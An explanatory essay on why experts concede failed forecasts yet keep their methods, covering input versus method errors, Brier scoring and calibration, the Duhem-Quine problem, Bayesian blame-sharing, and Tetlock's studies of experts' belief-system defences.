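# Why researchers concede failed predictions but keep the methods behind them

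## The difference between a wrong prediction and an unreliable method

Experts whose forecasts fail often accept the failure but keep trusting the method behind the forecast. An economist may concede that a predicted recession never came and still run the same model the next year. Psychologists have studied this reaction as a bias, and statisticians have studied the related problem of how much a track record can show about a forecaster.

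Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' predictions for almost twenty years, describes one case in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. In the 1980s, American liberals feared that Ronald Reagan's hard line was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism. Conservatives thought the United States could contain the Soviet Union but that the system would never change. Then Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms more radical than either camp had expected, and six years later the Soviet Union broke up. Both camps could see what had happened, yet Tetlock recalls that nearly everyone felt they had been right in some fashion. Conservatives, for instance, now held that American pressure had forced the change.

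A good method can produce a wrong forecast, and a forecaster who discarded the method after every miss would never keep one for long. Some of the researchers' reluctance to abandon their methods was probably vanity too.

### Outcome errors, input errors and method errors

A forecasting method is a repeatable procedure that turns information into a forecast. It includes the data, the model, the forecaster's judgement and the rules for combining them.

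Suppose a planner in 2010 wants to know when a port will handle 800,000 containers a year. The port handles 100,000 now, and traffic has been doubling every four years. Three doublings take twelve years, so the planner predicts 2022. In 2022, the port handles about 530,000. The forecast is an outcome error, meaning that it did not match what happened, whatever the cause.

The cause may be bad luck. Perhaps traffic was on course until a storm wrecked the cranes that January, and nobody in 2010 had reason to expect one. Or perhaps the planner took the growth rate from a table with a misprint, and the true doubling time was five years. The same calculation with the right figure gives 2025, and the port does pass 800,000 that year. The misprint is an input error, which is a wrong number or factual assumption used in a method that may itself be sound.

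A worse possibility is that all the growth came from a rival port that was closing down, and traffic stopped growing at 530,000 containers once the rival's last customers had moved. Then the past doubling was the wrong thing to extrapolate, and no correction to the rate would have fixed the forecast. That is a method error, a fault in the procedure itself, which will keep producing bad forecasts for this port and others. The 2022 figure is 530,000 in every one of these cases, so it can't show on its own which kind of error occurred.

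Researchers can tell an input error from a method error by rerunning the method with the correct input. Climate researchers have done this. In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA projected future warming under three scenarios. Scenario B, which they thought was perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. A climate projection combines a model's physics with an assumption about forcing, which is the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the planet's energy balance. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, therefore compared old projections with observations in two ways, by warming per decade and by warming per unit of forcing. The second comparison tests the physics more or less alone, because it removes the effect of wrong guesses about emissions.

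Of 17 projections, 10 agreed with observations on warming over time and 14 on warming per unit of forcing. Scenario B was one of those that agreed only on the second measure. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, largely because Hansen's group expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). In simple proportion, that explains only part of the scenario's 54% overshoot in warming, but the rest falls within the uncertainty of the measurements. The error therefore came mostly from the inputs rather than the model.

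Input errors can be hard to separate from method errors. Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to predict emissions, which depend on population, technology and human behaviour. That seems fair to the modellers, but the projection would still have misled a government that wanted to know how warm 2017 would be. And if a forecaster picks growth rates that are too high every time, what looks like a series of input errors is an error in the method, because choosing those rates is part of it.

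Errors in a method also persist when more data is collected. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, gathered nearly 2.5 million responses from the public but failed to predict Franklin Roosevelt's victory over Alf Landon. The pollster George Gallup predicted it from a small representative sample, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field. Another million responses of the same kind would not have improved the *Digest*'s forecast.

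### How to score a probability

The planner named a date, which is either right or wrong. Many forecasters give probabilities instead, and some readers see this as avoiding the question. Two critics wrote that 2024 was the year the election forecasters "gave up", because their forecasts were close to 50-50. But even odds are sometimes the best estimate anyone can make. The blog post *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) replied that the National Weather Service has not given up when it announces a 50% chance of rain.

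Still, there has to be some way for such a forecaster to do badly. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau that forecasters in many fields now use. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between that number and the stated probability, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who was certain and wrong every time. (Brier's own version adds the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together and so runs from 0 to 2; halving it gives the modern scale.) Here are three invented forecasts:

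| Day | Stated chance of rain | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90% | Rain (1) | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 30% | Dry (0) | 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 20% | Rain (1) | 0.64 |

The average score is about 0.25. A forecaster who says 50% every day scores exactly 0.25 whatever the weather, so these three days of apparently decent forecasts scored about the same as forecasts made with no knowledge of the weather. If Wednesday had stayed dry, the average would have been about 0.05.

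Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. If it rains on one in five days like Wednesday, a forecaster who says 20% on all of them will average 0.16, and one who rounds down to zero will average a worse 0.20. In the introductory *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) explains that statisticians call a score "proper" when stating one's real belief gives the best expected result.

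A Brier score means little without the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a class of similar cases. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. Someone who knew that frequency but couldn't tell one occasion from another could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21. The actual forecaster scored 0.095, less than half as much. But in a drier town where it rains one day in ten, forecasting the base rate every day would score 0.09, on MacKay's figures, so a score of 0.095 would be slightly worse than no skill. Forecasters can therefore easily build impressive-looking records in fields where the event they predict is rare.

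Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier also checked this, on 85 real forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is about right. When it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities of rain were far too high. This is an error in the method, but an easy one to fix, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

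A forecaster who quotes the base rate of rain every day will be well calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *Expert Political judgment*, a short summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, says that he therefore also scored his experts on discrimination, meaning how far they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that did not.

### What a single result can show

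If a forecaster is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred events given a 20% chance will happen, and it would count against the forecaster if none ever did. Rain on Wednesday therefore can't show whether the 20% forecast for that day was wrong, but a long list of days given 20%, with rain on half of them, would discredit it.

Nate Silver made the best-known defence of this kind after the 2016 presidential election. His site, FiveThirtyEight, had given Donald Trump a chance of about 30%, and many people blamed the forecasters when Trump won. Silver told WNYC Studios' *Can We Trust the Polls?* that the forecast "did a great job" because very few others had put Trump's chance so high. The comparison with rivals is the stronger part of his argument, since a 30% forecast has a squared error of 0.49 on this election and a 5% forecast has one of 0.90. But one election is too little evidence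 that the forecast "did a great job", and a forecaster with a bad model could have said the same thing about unlikely events.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated under generous assumptions how many elections it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a pundit who tosses a coin. Their forecaster picks the winner three times in four, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit and a 12.5% chance of being behind; otherwise they are tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years.

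It might seem that fifty states give fifty tests each time. They don't, because the errors go together: if certain voters avoid pollsters in one state, they probably avoid them in the next. Grimmer and colleagues write the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy, over N states and T elections, as

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N·T) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between errors in different states. More states shrink the part with N in it. Only more elections shrink σ²ρ/T.

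Forecasters who answer many unrelated questions are in a better position, but luck still averages out slowly. MacKay considers a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten percentage points off on questions that are effectively coin tosses. The error worsens the score by 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves the score on any one question by 0.1. This forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating somebody who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400.

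A successful prediction doesn't prove that a method is reliable either. MacKay won a World Cup prediction contest in the mathematics department at York in 2010 by a margin of 0.002. By MacKay's own rule of thumb, the margin must be about 0.02 to be nearly sure that the best forecaster won, and MacKay concludes that the victory was probably luck. A method can also succeed because its errors cancel out. Several climate models of the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them warm too readily, but they also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the total forcing too small. Their temperature projections were close to the warming that occurred. One of these projections, published by J. M. Mitchell in 1970, has the second-best score for warming over time of all those Hausfather and colleagues examined, but it fails their test of warming per unit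 of forcing.

People find it hard to keep results and methods apart even when they mean to. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of decisions and the odds the decision-maker had faced. In one, a physician chose a heart operation that would probably add years to a man's life but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the man lived and at −0.05 when he died. Students who were asked about it felt that they should not take the outcome into account. The sample was small, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists the repeat as successful.

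So a forecaster who complains that the public judges by results has a point. But Baron and Hershey note that the death should have made no difference to the students because they knew everything the physician knew. When an observer cannot see what went into a decision, a bad result is reasonable evidence that something in it was bad. People can also learn about the odds from results when similar cases recur, as they can learn about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it.

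After a failed prediction, the expert remembers the reasoning behind it, finds it sensible and discounts the result, while the critic has little except the result to go on. Both may be acting reasonably, but the expert may also be fooling himself, because a person with a broken method will usually find the reasoning sensible too. The camps that had misread the Soviet Union could have blamed bad luck or a wrong assumption about a single leader, and the unexpected outcome alone would not have shown whether they were right.

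## How much blame a method deserves after a miss

Besides using the doubling rule, the port planner assumed that the table of past traffic was accurate, that new customers would keep coming, and that no storm would wreck the cranes. These are auxiliary assumptions, which a forecaster needs to derive a prediction from a theory or method. When the port fell short of the forecast in 2022, the planner could conclude that the rule or at least one of the assumptions was false, but not which.

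Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in laboratory work. A physicist whose prediction fails learns that at least one of the hypotheses behind it is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*). In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that a person could in principle keep almost any belief by giving up enough others. Philosophers now call this the Duhem-Quine problem. Applied without limit, it would excuse everyone, including a weather forecaster who was wrong every day for a year and kept blaming the thermometers.

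### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers twice proposed an unknown planet to explain why a known one did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and they were right only the first time. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and a year later astronomers found Neptune with a telescope. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it did not. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Newton's theory was therefore at fault for the failed prediction about Mercury, whereas the one about Uranus had failed because of a separate assumption about how many planets there were.

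The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, thought that scientists were right to look for missing planets before giving up Newton's theory. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of central claims (for Newtonians, the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation) and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions about, for example, the number of planets or how air bends light. When a prediction fails, scientists change assumptions in the belt and keep the core.

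Researchers could explain away failed predictions for ever, so there has to be a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out Lakatos's two conditions. Each new version of a theory must predict something that neither earlier versions nor rivals predicted, and some of those new predictions must come true. A research programme that meets both conditions is "progressive", and one that doesn't is "degenerating". Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later, and it did. Marxists, by contrast, predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial country. Neither happened, and Lakatos complained that the Marxists' explanations were "all cooked up after the event".

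Neptune passes this test easily. Vulcan meets the first condition, because it was a bold prediction that anyone with a telescope could check, but fails the second. Nobody could have known that when Le Verrier proposed it, and he had good reason to expect another planet because he had already found Neptune this way. Lakatos accepted that the test is slow. Programmes may need decades to produce results, and a scientist may honestly stick with a degenerating one as long as the record stays public. That rule is reasonable for scientists choosing what to work on, but less useful to a government that has to decide this year whether to rely on a forecast, because it sets no limit on failed repairs.

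### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Bayesian reasoning offers a way to divide the blame among the assumptions behind a prediction. Researchers give each assumption a starting probability, estimate how likely the miss would have been if the assumption were true and if it were false, and shift their belief towards whichever makes the miss more likely.

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this in 1979 to a dispute about the moon's slow acceleration in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, and astronomers counted this as a triumph. Then Adams, who had also done the Neptune calculation, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the same observations now contradicted the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and blamed the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects were too small to matter. In a 1982 sequel,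 *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling calls their reactions to success and failure strikingly lopsided but argues that they were rational.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out the arithmetic. Give Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction 0.6. If both are true, the observed speeding-up is impossible. If friction is negligible and Newton is wrong, it has some tiny probability ε, because hardly any rival theory predicted it either. If friction matters, the probability is 50ε, whether Newton is right or wrong. Averaging over the two possibilities for friction gives

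- if Newton is right: 0.4 × 50ε = 20ε
- if Newton is wrong: 0.6 × ε + 0.4 × 50ε = 20.6ε

The two figures are almost equal, so the observation is hardly any evidence about Newton's theory, whose probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.897. The probability of the assumption about friction falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Dorling later found that Newton's high starting probability matters much less than it seems. With the starting figures exchanged, 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the assumption, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the assumption still drops to 0.067. The theory was protected mainly because its rivals couldn't explain the moon either. Dorling points out that theories in the social sciences usually lack this protection, because somebody nearly always has a plausible alternative that predicts the awkward result. Rising wages counted heavily against Marx because other theories predicted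 them. Political and economic forecasters are mostly in Marx's position, and they can't easily claim that nobody could have known if a rival got the event right with the same information.

A miss can even count in a theory's favour. Dorling imagines Marx correctly predicting an unlikely revolution and getting only the date wrong. The revolution would still be easier to explain on Marx's theory than on its rivals. But this works only if the event happens and was unlikely on the rival theories. An economist who predicts a recession that comes four years late has met only the first condition, since recessions happen every so often anyway.

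Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, objected that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the Duhem-Quine problem has none, and proposed a different one. It applies when a result bears on the theory only by showing that the theory and the auxiliary assumption can't both be true. If h is the probability of the theory before the miss, and a is the probability of the auxiliary assumption supposing the theory is true, the theory's new probability is

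h × (1 − a) / (1 − a × h)

If a theory has a probability of 0.8 before a failed prediction, the failure lowers it to 0.62 when the auxiliary assumption, such as that the inputs were accurate, had a probability of 0.6, and to 0.17 when that assumption had a probability of 0.95. So a forecaster who was sure of the inputs beforehand can't put much of the blame on them afterwards.

Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, uses this formula to argue that people can hold on to a belief against the evidence without wishful thinking, because a perfectly rational person with a strong prior belief would do the same. Gershman leaves open whether real people are rational in this way, but describes an experiment by Dorfman and colleagues which suggests that they partly are. Players chose between two mines in search of gold. Some knew that a bandit sometimes swapped the contents for rocks, and others knew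 that a tycoon sometimes swapped them for gold, but nobody knew when. Players learned more from finding rocks when the tycoon was around than when the bandit was, as they should have, because the tycoon never planted rocks. Overall, though, they learned more from good results than from bad ones.

### One miss and four misses

For forecasts, the calculation also has to allow for bad luck. Suppose a method is sound with probability 0.8 and its input is correct with probability 0.6, independently of each other. If the method is sound and the input is correct, the forecast misses one time in ten. If the input is correct but the method is unsound, it misses seven times in ten. If the input is wrong, it misses nine times in ten, whether or not the method is sound.

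| Method | Input | Probability beforehand | Chance of a miss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.288 |
| Unsound | Correct | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.084 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 |

The products add up to 0.492, the overall chance of a miss. The two rows with a sound method contribute 0.336 of it, so after one miss the probability that the method is sound is 0.336/0.492, or 0.68. The two rows with a correct input contribute 0.132, so the probability that the input was correct is 0.132/0.492, or 0.27. The forecaster can reasonably say that the input was probably wrong and keep using the method.

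But the miss still makes the method less likely to be sound, and a forecaster who blames the input and moves on will tend to forget that. Suppose each later forecast uses a fresh input, again correct with probability 0.6. A sound method will miss with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, and an unsound one with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. Each miss therefore multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 0.42/0.78, or about 0.54. If the odds start at 4 to 1, the probability that the method is sound falls to 0.54 after the second miss, 0.38 after the third and 0.25 after the fourth.

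The forecaster may not notice this happening, because each excuse is plausible on its own. After four misses, there is a 56% chance that any given input was wrong, but only about a 17% chance that all four were. A forecaster can therefore reasonably blame an input once, but not a new input after every miss. The danger is greatest for methods with many adjustable inputs, such as Bio Anchors, a 2020 model of when AI might transform the economy, because there is always another input to blame.

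If the four misses instead all come from one bad number that the forecaster used in every forecast, and the chances are otherwise the same, the method still stands at 0.72, because that one mistake explains all four.

Checking the input after the first miss also helps a great deal. If the forecaster finds that the input was wrong, confidence in the method returns to its original 0.8, but if the input was right, confidence drops to 0.36.

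### Who chooses the starting probabilities

These results depend on the starting probabilities. A critic might think the method sound with probability 0.6 and the input correct with probability 0.8. After the same miss, the critic's probability falls to 0.35 for the method and 0.60 for the input. The critic therefore blames the method while the forecaster blames the input, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

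Mayo's main objection to the Bayesian treatment is that being able to describe a decision in Bayesian terms doesn't show that it was right. Mayo calls the moon calculation a "homework problem", in which one looks for probabilities that give the answer the astronomers reached. Mayo also notes that if the theory and the auxiliary assumption swap places throughout the calculation, the blame falls on the theory.

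Like the starting probabilities, the example's figure of 0.7 for the chance that an unsound method would miss with a correct input is open to dispute, because it was simply a choice. A method can be unsound in countless ways, including some that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, said that finding the equivalent figure for scientific theories would mean having to "predict the future course of the history of science". Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, defends Bayesian methods but counts unforeseen theories among their open problems, and doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution.

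Mayo would rather test the auxiliary assumption separately. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse to see whether the sun bent their light as Einstein predicted, and one set of results disagreed with the prediction. Arthur Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, blamed a distorted mirror. His belief only made opponents more suspicious, and the case was eventually decided by a detailed analysis of the data, which showed that the mirror was at fault. Mayo also distinguishes having positive evidence against an auxiliary assumption from merely being unable to rule out a fault in it. Researchers who merely can't rule out a fault don't yet know where the error lies. On this view, the moon's motion alone did not justify cutting the probability of the assumption about friction to 0.003.

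Mayo's advice is clearly right where forecasters can follow it, as the port planner can by finding a second copy of the traffic table. But an expert on the Soviet Union can't rerun the 1980s with a different general secretary, so how much to blame the method has to depend heavily on the starting probabilities. These matter less as misses accumulate. Someone who begins 95% sure of the method in the example should be less than 50% sure of it after five misses, if each miss counts in full.

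### Telling a fair excuse from an unfair one

The easiest check is whether the forecaster stated the weakness beforehand. In the example, the method stayed at 0.68 because the forecaster had only 60% confidence in the input. With 95% confidence, it would have fallen to 0.44. After a miss, it is tempting to remember having had the lower confidence, and only a written record can settle which figure the forecaster held. A forecaster who doubts the input should also be less confident in the forecast. At 60% confidence in the input, the overall chance of a miss was 0.492, so the forecaster should have expected the forecast to come true only about half the time. It is inconsistent to announce 90% confidence in a forecast and later explain that the data were always shaky. A long list of caveats is no better if the forecaster leaves the stated probability unchanged, because something on the list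 will nearly always happen.

An excuse should also apply to successes. In the example, a forecast with a wrong input misses nine times in ten whether the method is sound or not, so neither a miss nor a hit with a wrong input is evidence about the method. If the polling data were too poor for a failed forecast to count, then a correct forecast from data just as poor was luck. Ignoring this can badly distort a record. With one hit and four misses, the method in the example should stand at 0.47, but a forecaster who takes full credit for the hit and excuses every miss will put it at 0.91. The astronomers who celebrated Laplace's result and discounted Adams's correction had a better case than most for treating the two differently, because a precise numerical success is harder to get by chance than a vague one, such as a correct prediction of "growing tensions".

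Lakatos's test applies to forecasting with little change, since a good excuse leads to a new prediction. If a misprint in the table caused the planner's error, other forecasts that relied on the table should be wrong in the same direction, and the correct figure should give a date that works. The planner can check the first prediction at once and the second by 2025. Even the excuse of bad luck can be tested, because it implies that the method should do well next time. Political experts often plead that "it almost happened", which usually leaves nothing further to check.

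The last test is whether the misses are all in the same direction. Unrelated input errors and bad luck should make some forecasts too high and others too low. If the two directions are equally likely, four misses will all fall on the same side one time in eight, and eight misses one time in 128. A planner who has overestimated traffic at eight ports can still find a different reason for each, but a habit of choosing high growth rates is a more likely explanation. This test requires the misses to be independent. Eight ports that suffered in the same recession provide little more evidence than one, and the same is true of the fifty states in a single election. A planner whose predicted dates have always been about three years too early can add three years to later forecasts and see whether the errors start to fall on both sides.

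## The excuses experts gave after failed political forecasts

Tetlock collected written forecasts from specialists on three countries, then asked them how they interpreted the outcomes once these were clear. He reports the results in Study 2 of *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998).

The forecasts covered five years. In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether the Communist Party would tighten its control. He asked a second group whether white minority rule in South Africa would last, and a third whether Quebec would leave Canada. All of them stated how confident they were. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994, and Quebec is still part of Canada. Forecasts made with at least 80% confidence came true at most 40% of the time.

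In the later interviews, the specialists used 9-point scales to rate how much they still trusted their reading of the country's politics. They also rated how far they agreed with several arguments that would protect that reading from a failed forecast. Tetlock calls such arguments belief-system defences.

### Four defences

One defence is that other conditions changed. Nearly every political forecast assumes that nothing else important will happen, but something usually does. A specialist who expected more repression in Moscow could say that the forecast assumed a leadership willing to use force. The specialist would then be blaming an auxiliary assumption, much as Le Verrier blamed the assumed number of planets.

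Another excuse was that the predicted event almost happened. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup that failed within days. Specialists who had predicted a harsher regime tended to say that the coup had nearly succeeded and would have proved them right. Those who had expected white rule to continue in South Africa often argued that it might have if F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela had not led the two sides. Specialists who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum, in which Quebec voted to stay by about one percentage point.

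A forecaster can also admit that the date was wrong but still expect the event to happen. Someone who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could say that the referendum only delayed its departure. That may be true, but unless the forecaster names a new date, nobody can ever show that the prediction failed.

The last defence is that politics depends too much on chance for forecasting to be a serious test of anyone's understanding. It is much broader than the others because it can excuse any failed political forecast, whereas the claim that the coup nearly succeeded excuses only one forecast about one country.

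### What the ratings showed

The specialists who had been wrong were almost as confident in their own reading as those who had been right, with average ratings of 6.5 and 6.8. The two groups differed much more over the value of forecasting. Agreement that forecasting is not a serious test averaged 7.2 among those who had been wrong and 4.2 among those who had been right. If chance dominates politics, it affects successful forecasts too, so at least one group was probably judging forecasting by how well its own forecasts had turned out.

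The specialists who had been wrong generally agreed with the defences more than the others did, except for the near-miss argument in Canada and the timing argument in South Africa. The Canadian exception probably arose because the Quebec vote really was close, which a specialist could admit without having a forecast to defend. The South African one probably arose because most of the specialists who had been wrong had predicted that the existing system would survive, and once it had ended, it made little sense to say that this prediction would still come true. If so, these exceptions suggest that the specialists chose defences that fitted the facts rather than accepting any excuse available.

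The study has serious limits. The groups were small, so the narrow gap between 6.5 and 6.8 can't establish that being wrong made no difference to confidence. Ratings made after the event also don't show how far anyone's confidence fell, since the specialists who were wrong may have started out more confident than the rest. Three countries provide only three outcomes, however many specialists comment on them. If the Moscow coup had succeeded, many of the Soviet specialists would have switched between the accurate and inaccurate groups without having reasoned any differently.

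### Who used the defences most

Study 1 of the same paper gives more reason to doubt the near-miss defence. Tetlock gave experts on history and international affairs "what if" claims that threatened theories many of them held. One such theory is that states always join forces against any country that grows too powerful, so Hitler was bound to lose. The claim used to challenge it was that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. Experts committed to the theory resisted this claim more than others did. They seldom denied that Göring could have continued the raids, and more often said that doing so would have made no difference in the end.

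Experts tended to reject near misses that threatened their theories and to accept those that excused their failed forecasts. Either response could be correct in a particular case. If the theory about balances of power is true, its supporters were right to think that Göring's choice mattered little. But both tendencies were strongest in the same kind of person, which is harder to explain by the facts of each case.

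Those people scored high on need for closure, the wish to settle on an explanation quickly and stick to it. Tetlock measured it partly with eight statements, for example about disliking questions that have many possible answers. He also asked the experts to say briefly whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was. Two raters who did not know his hypotheses scored the answers from 1 to 7, giving low scores to answers that listed only causes pushing one way and high scores to those that fitted opposing causes together. Experts with a high need for closure tended to give simpler answers, so Tetlock combined the two measures.

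He also looked at whether the defences kept experts confident, a question he returned to in a 2002 book chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. Experts who had been wrong and defended themselves strongly mostly kept their confidence, while those who had been wrong and did not defend themselves lowered it. The results fit a chain in which need for closure leads people to use defences, which keep their confidence up. Psychologists call this mediation because need for closure affects confidence through the defences.

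Correlations can't establish that the excuses came first and kept experts confident in their theories. An expert who still trusts a theory, for good reasons or bad, will naturally agree when an interviewer suggests that the forecast nearly came true, so the excuse may only express confidence the expert already had. Original confidence is a further complication, because the experts who had been surest of their forecasts also used the most defences. The reason could be wounded pride, but someone who said 90% also has more to explain than someone who said 55%.

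### How far beliefs should have moved

To show that experts changed their minds too little, a researcher needs to know how much they should have changed them. Tetlock dealt with this in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by holding experts to their own earlier statements. The book drew on a much larger collection of forecasts, which Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put at 82,361 by 2003.

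Suppose an expert in 1988 is 80% sure that the Soviet leadership is committed to repression. If that reading is right, the expert thinks, there is a 90% chance that the Party will tighten its grip within five years. If rival experts are right, the chance is only 30%. The five years pass and the Party does not tighten its grip. The expert's own figures gave this result a probability of 10% on the preferred reading and 70% on the rival one, so confidence in the preferred reading should now be

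0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36

The expert should therefore lower their estimate by 44 percentage points, from 80% to 36%. Tetlock compared drops like this with the changes experts actually made.

How much experts changed their minds depended on how they thought. Tetlock borrowed a contrast from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's detailed review of Tetlock's book, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the required change in their beliefs and hedgehogs about 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end up 54% sure of the original reading and a typical hedgehog 72% sure. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

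Tetlock's calculation provides much better evidence than the interviews. A strong prior belief can justify keeping a theory after a failed prediction, as it did for Newton's theory and the moon, but the calculation already allows for that. Each expert chose both the starting figure and the probabilities that determined how much the result should count. A hedgehog who moved only a fifth of the way to the calculated figure was therefore inconsistent by their own standards, whatever the truth about the Soviet Union.

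In those five years, the experts learned more than whether the forecast came true. For instance, they learned that hardliners had tried to take power, which might be a good reason to keep some faith in the original reading. But a consistent expert can't expect beforehand that extra information will always help a theory, so over many unrelated cases the changes in belief should average about the full amount, with some too large and others too small. They averaged far less. This defence of the experts is stronger if only a few big events lie behind most of the changes, since the extra information could then have favoured the losing side by luck.

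Experts made a related mistake when they first stated their forecasts. Unless prompted, they nearly always gave the odds that would hold if their own view of the world were correct. In the example, those odds would be 90%, but the expert should have said 78% to allow for the one-in-five chance that the rivals were right. Tetlock named overconfidence as the book's major finding in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. This habit would produce overconfidence even in an expert who understood the country well.

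Many experts also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they actually had. Foxes did this less than hedgehogs. An expert who gave an outcome a 20% chance but remembers giving it 60% sees little need for an excuse or a change of mind.

### The hedgehogs' replies

Foxes were also better forecasters than hedgehogs, both in calibration and in telling likely events from unlikely ones. Tetlock gave the hedgehogs a chapter of the book to respond. Collins finds the chapter somewhat amusing, because people who had first considered themselves good forecasters now sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting.

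The experts gave the defences from the earlier interviews and several more. Some pleaded bad luck, which CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists alongside bad timing and the close call. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. An analyst who had exaggerated the danger of a war could say that a false alarm does less harm than a surprise attack. That may justify preparing for war, but it doesn't justify overstating how likely war is.

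Tetlock adjusted the scores to give hedgehogs credit for near misses and for mistakes on the safe side, but they still scored worse than the foxes. He also found that experts who wanted a near miss to count in their favour almost never asked for the same leniency for others.

Some hedgehogs objected that the questions covered too short a period. Individual events might be hard to predict, they said, but the long-run direction of the world was clear. But the hedgehogs came from all over the political spectrum and disagreed about what that direction was, so most of them had to be wrong.

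The case for hedgehogs was stronger for groups than for individuals. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors fell in different directions and cancelled out. A reader who consults many hedgehogs may therefore do well, but a single hedgehog's confidence ought to depend on how often that person's own approach works.

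Open-mindedness also led to errors. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec, Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up. He then split the question into detailed scenarios involving election results, recessions and the level of ill feeling. The probabilities should have added up to 1, as they had for the simple question, but the totals for the scenarios averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes. Foxes could imagine how each story might happen and gave too much weight to all of them. When foxes scaled their figures back to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. Finding every near miss plausible is therefore also a mistake, though the opposite of the one that protects a favourite theory.

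The argument over hedgehogs went on for years. In 2011 the economist John Cochrane defended them, and Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of his defences had already been considered.

### When a defence may be true

Tetlock accepts that any of these defences may be correct in a particular case, and warns against automatically treating them as signs of bias. The 1991 Soviet coup attempt could have succeeded, conditions do change, and some predictions come true late.

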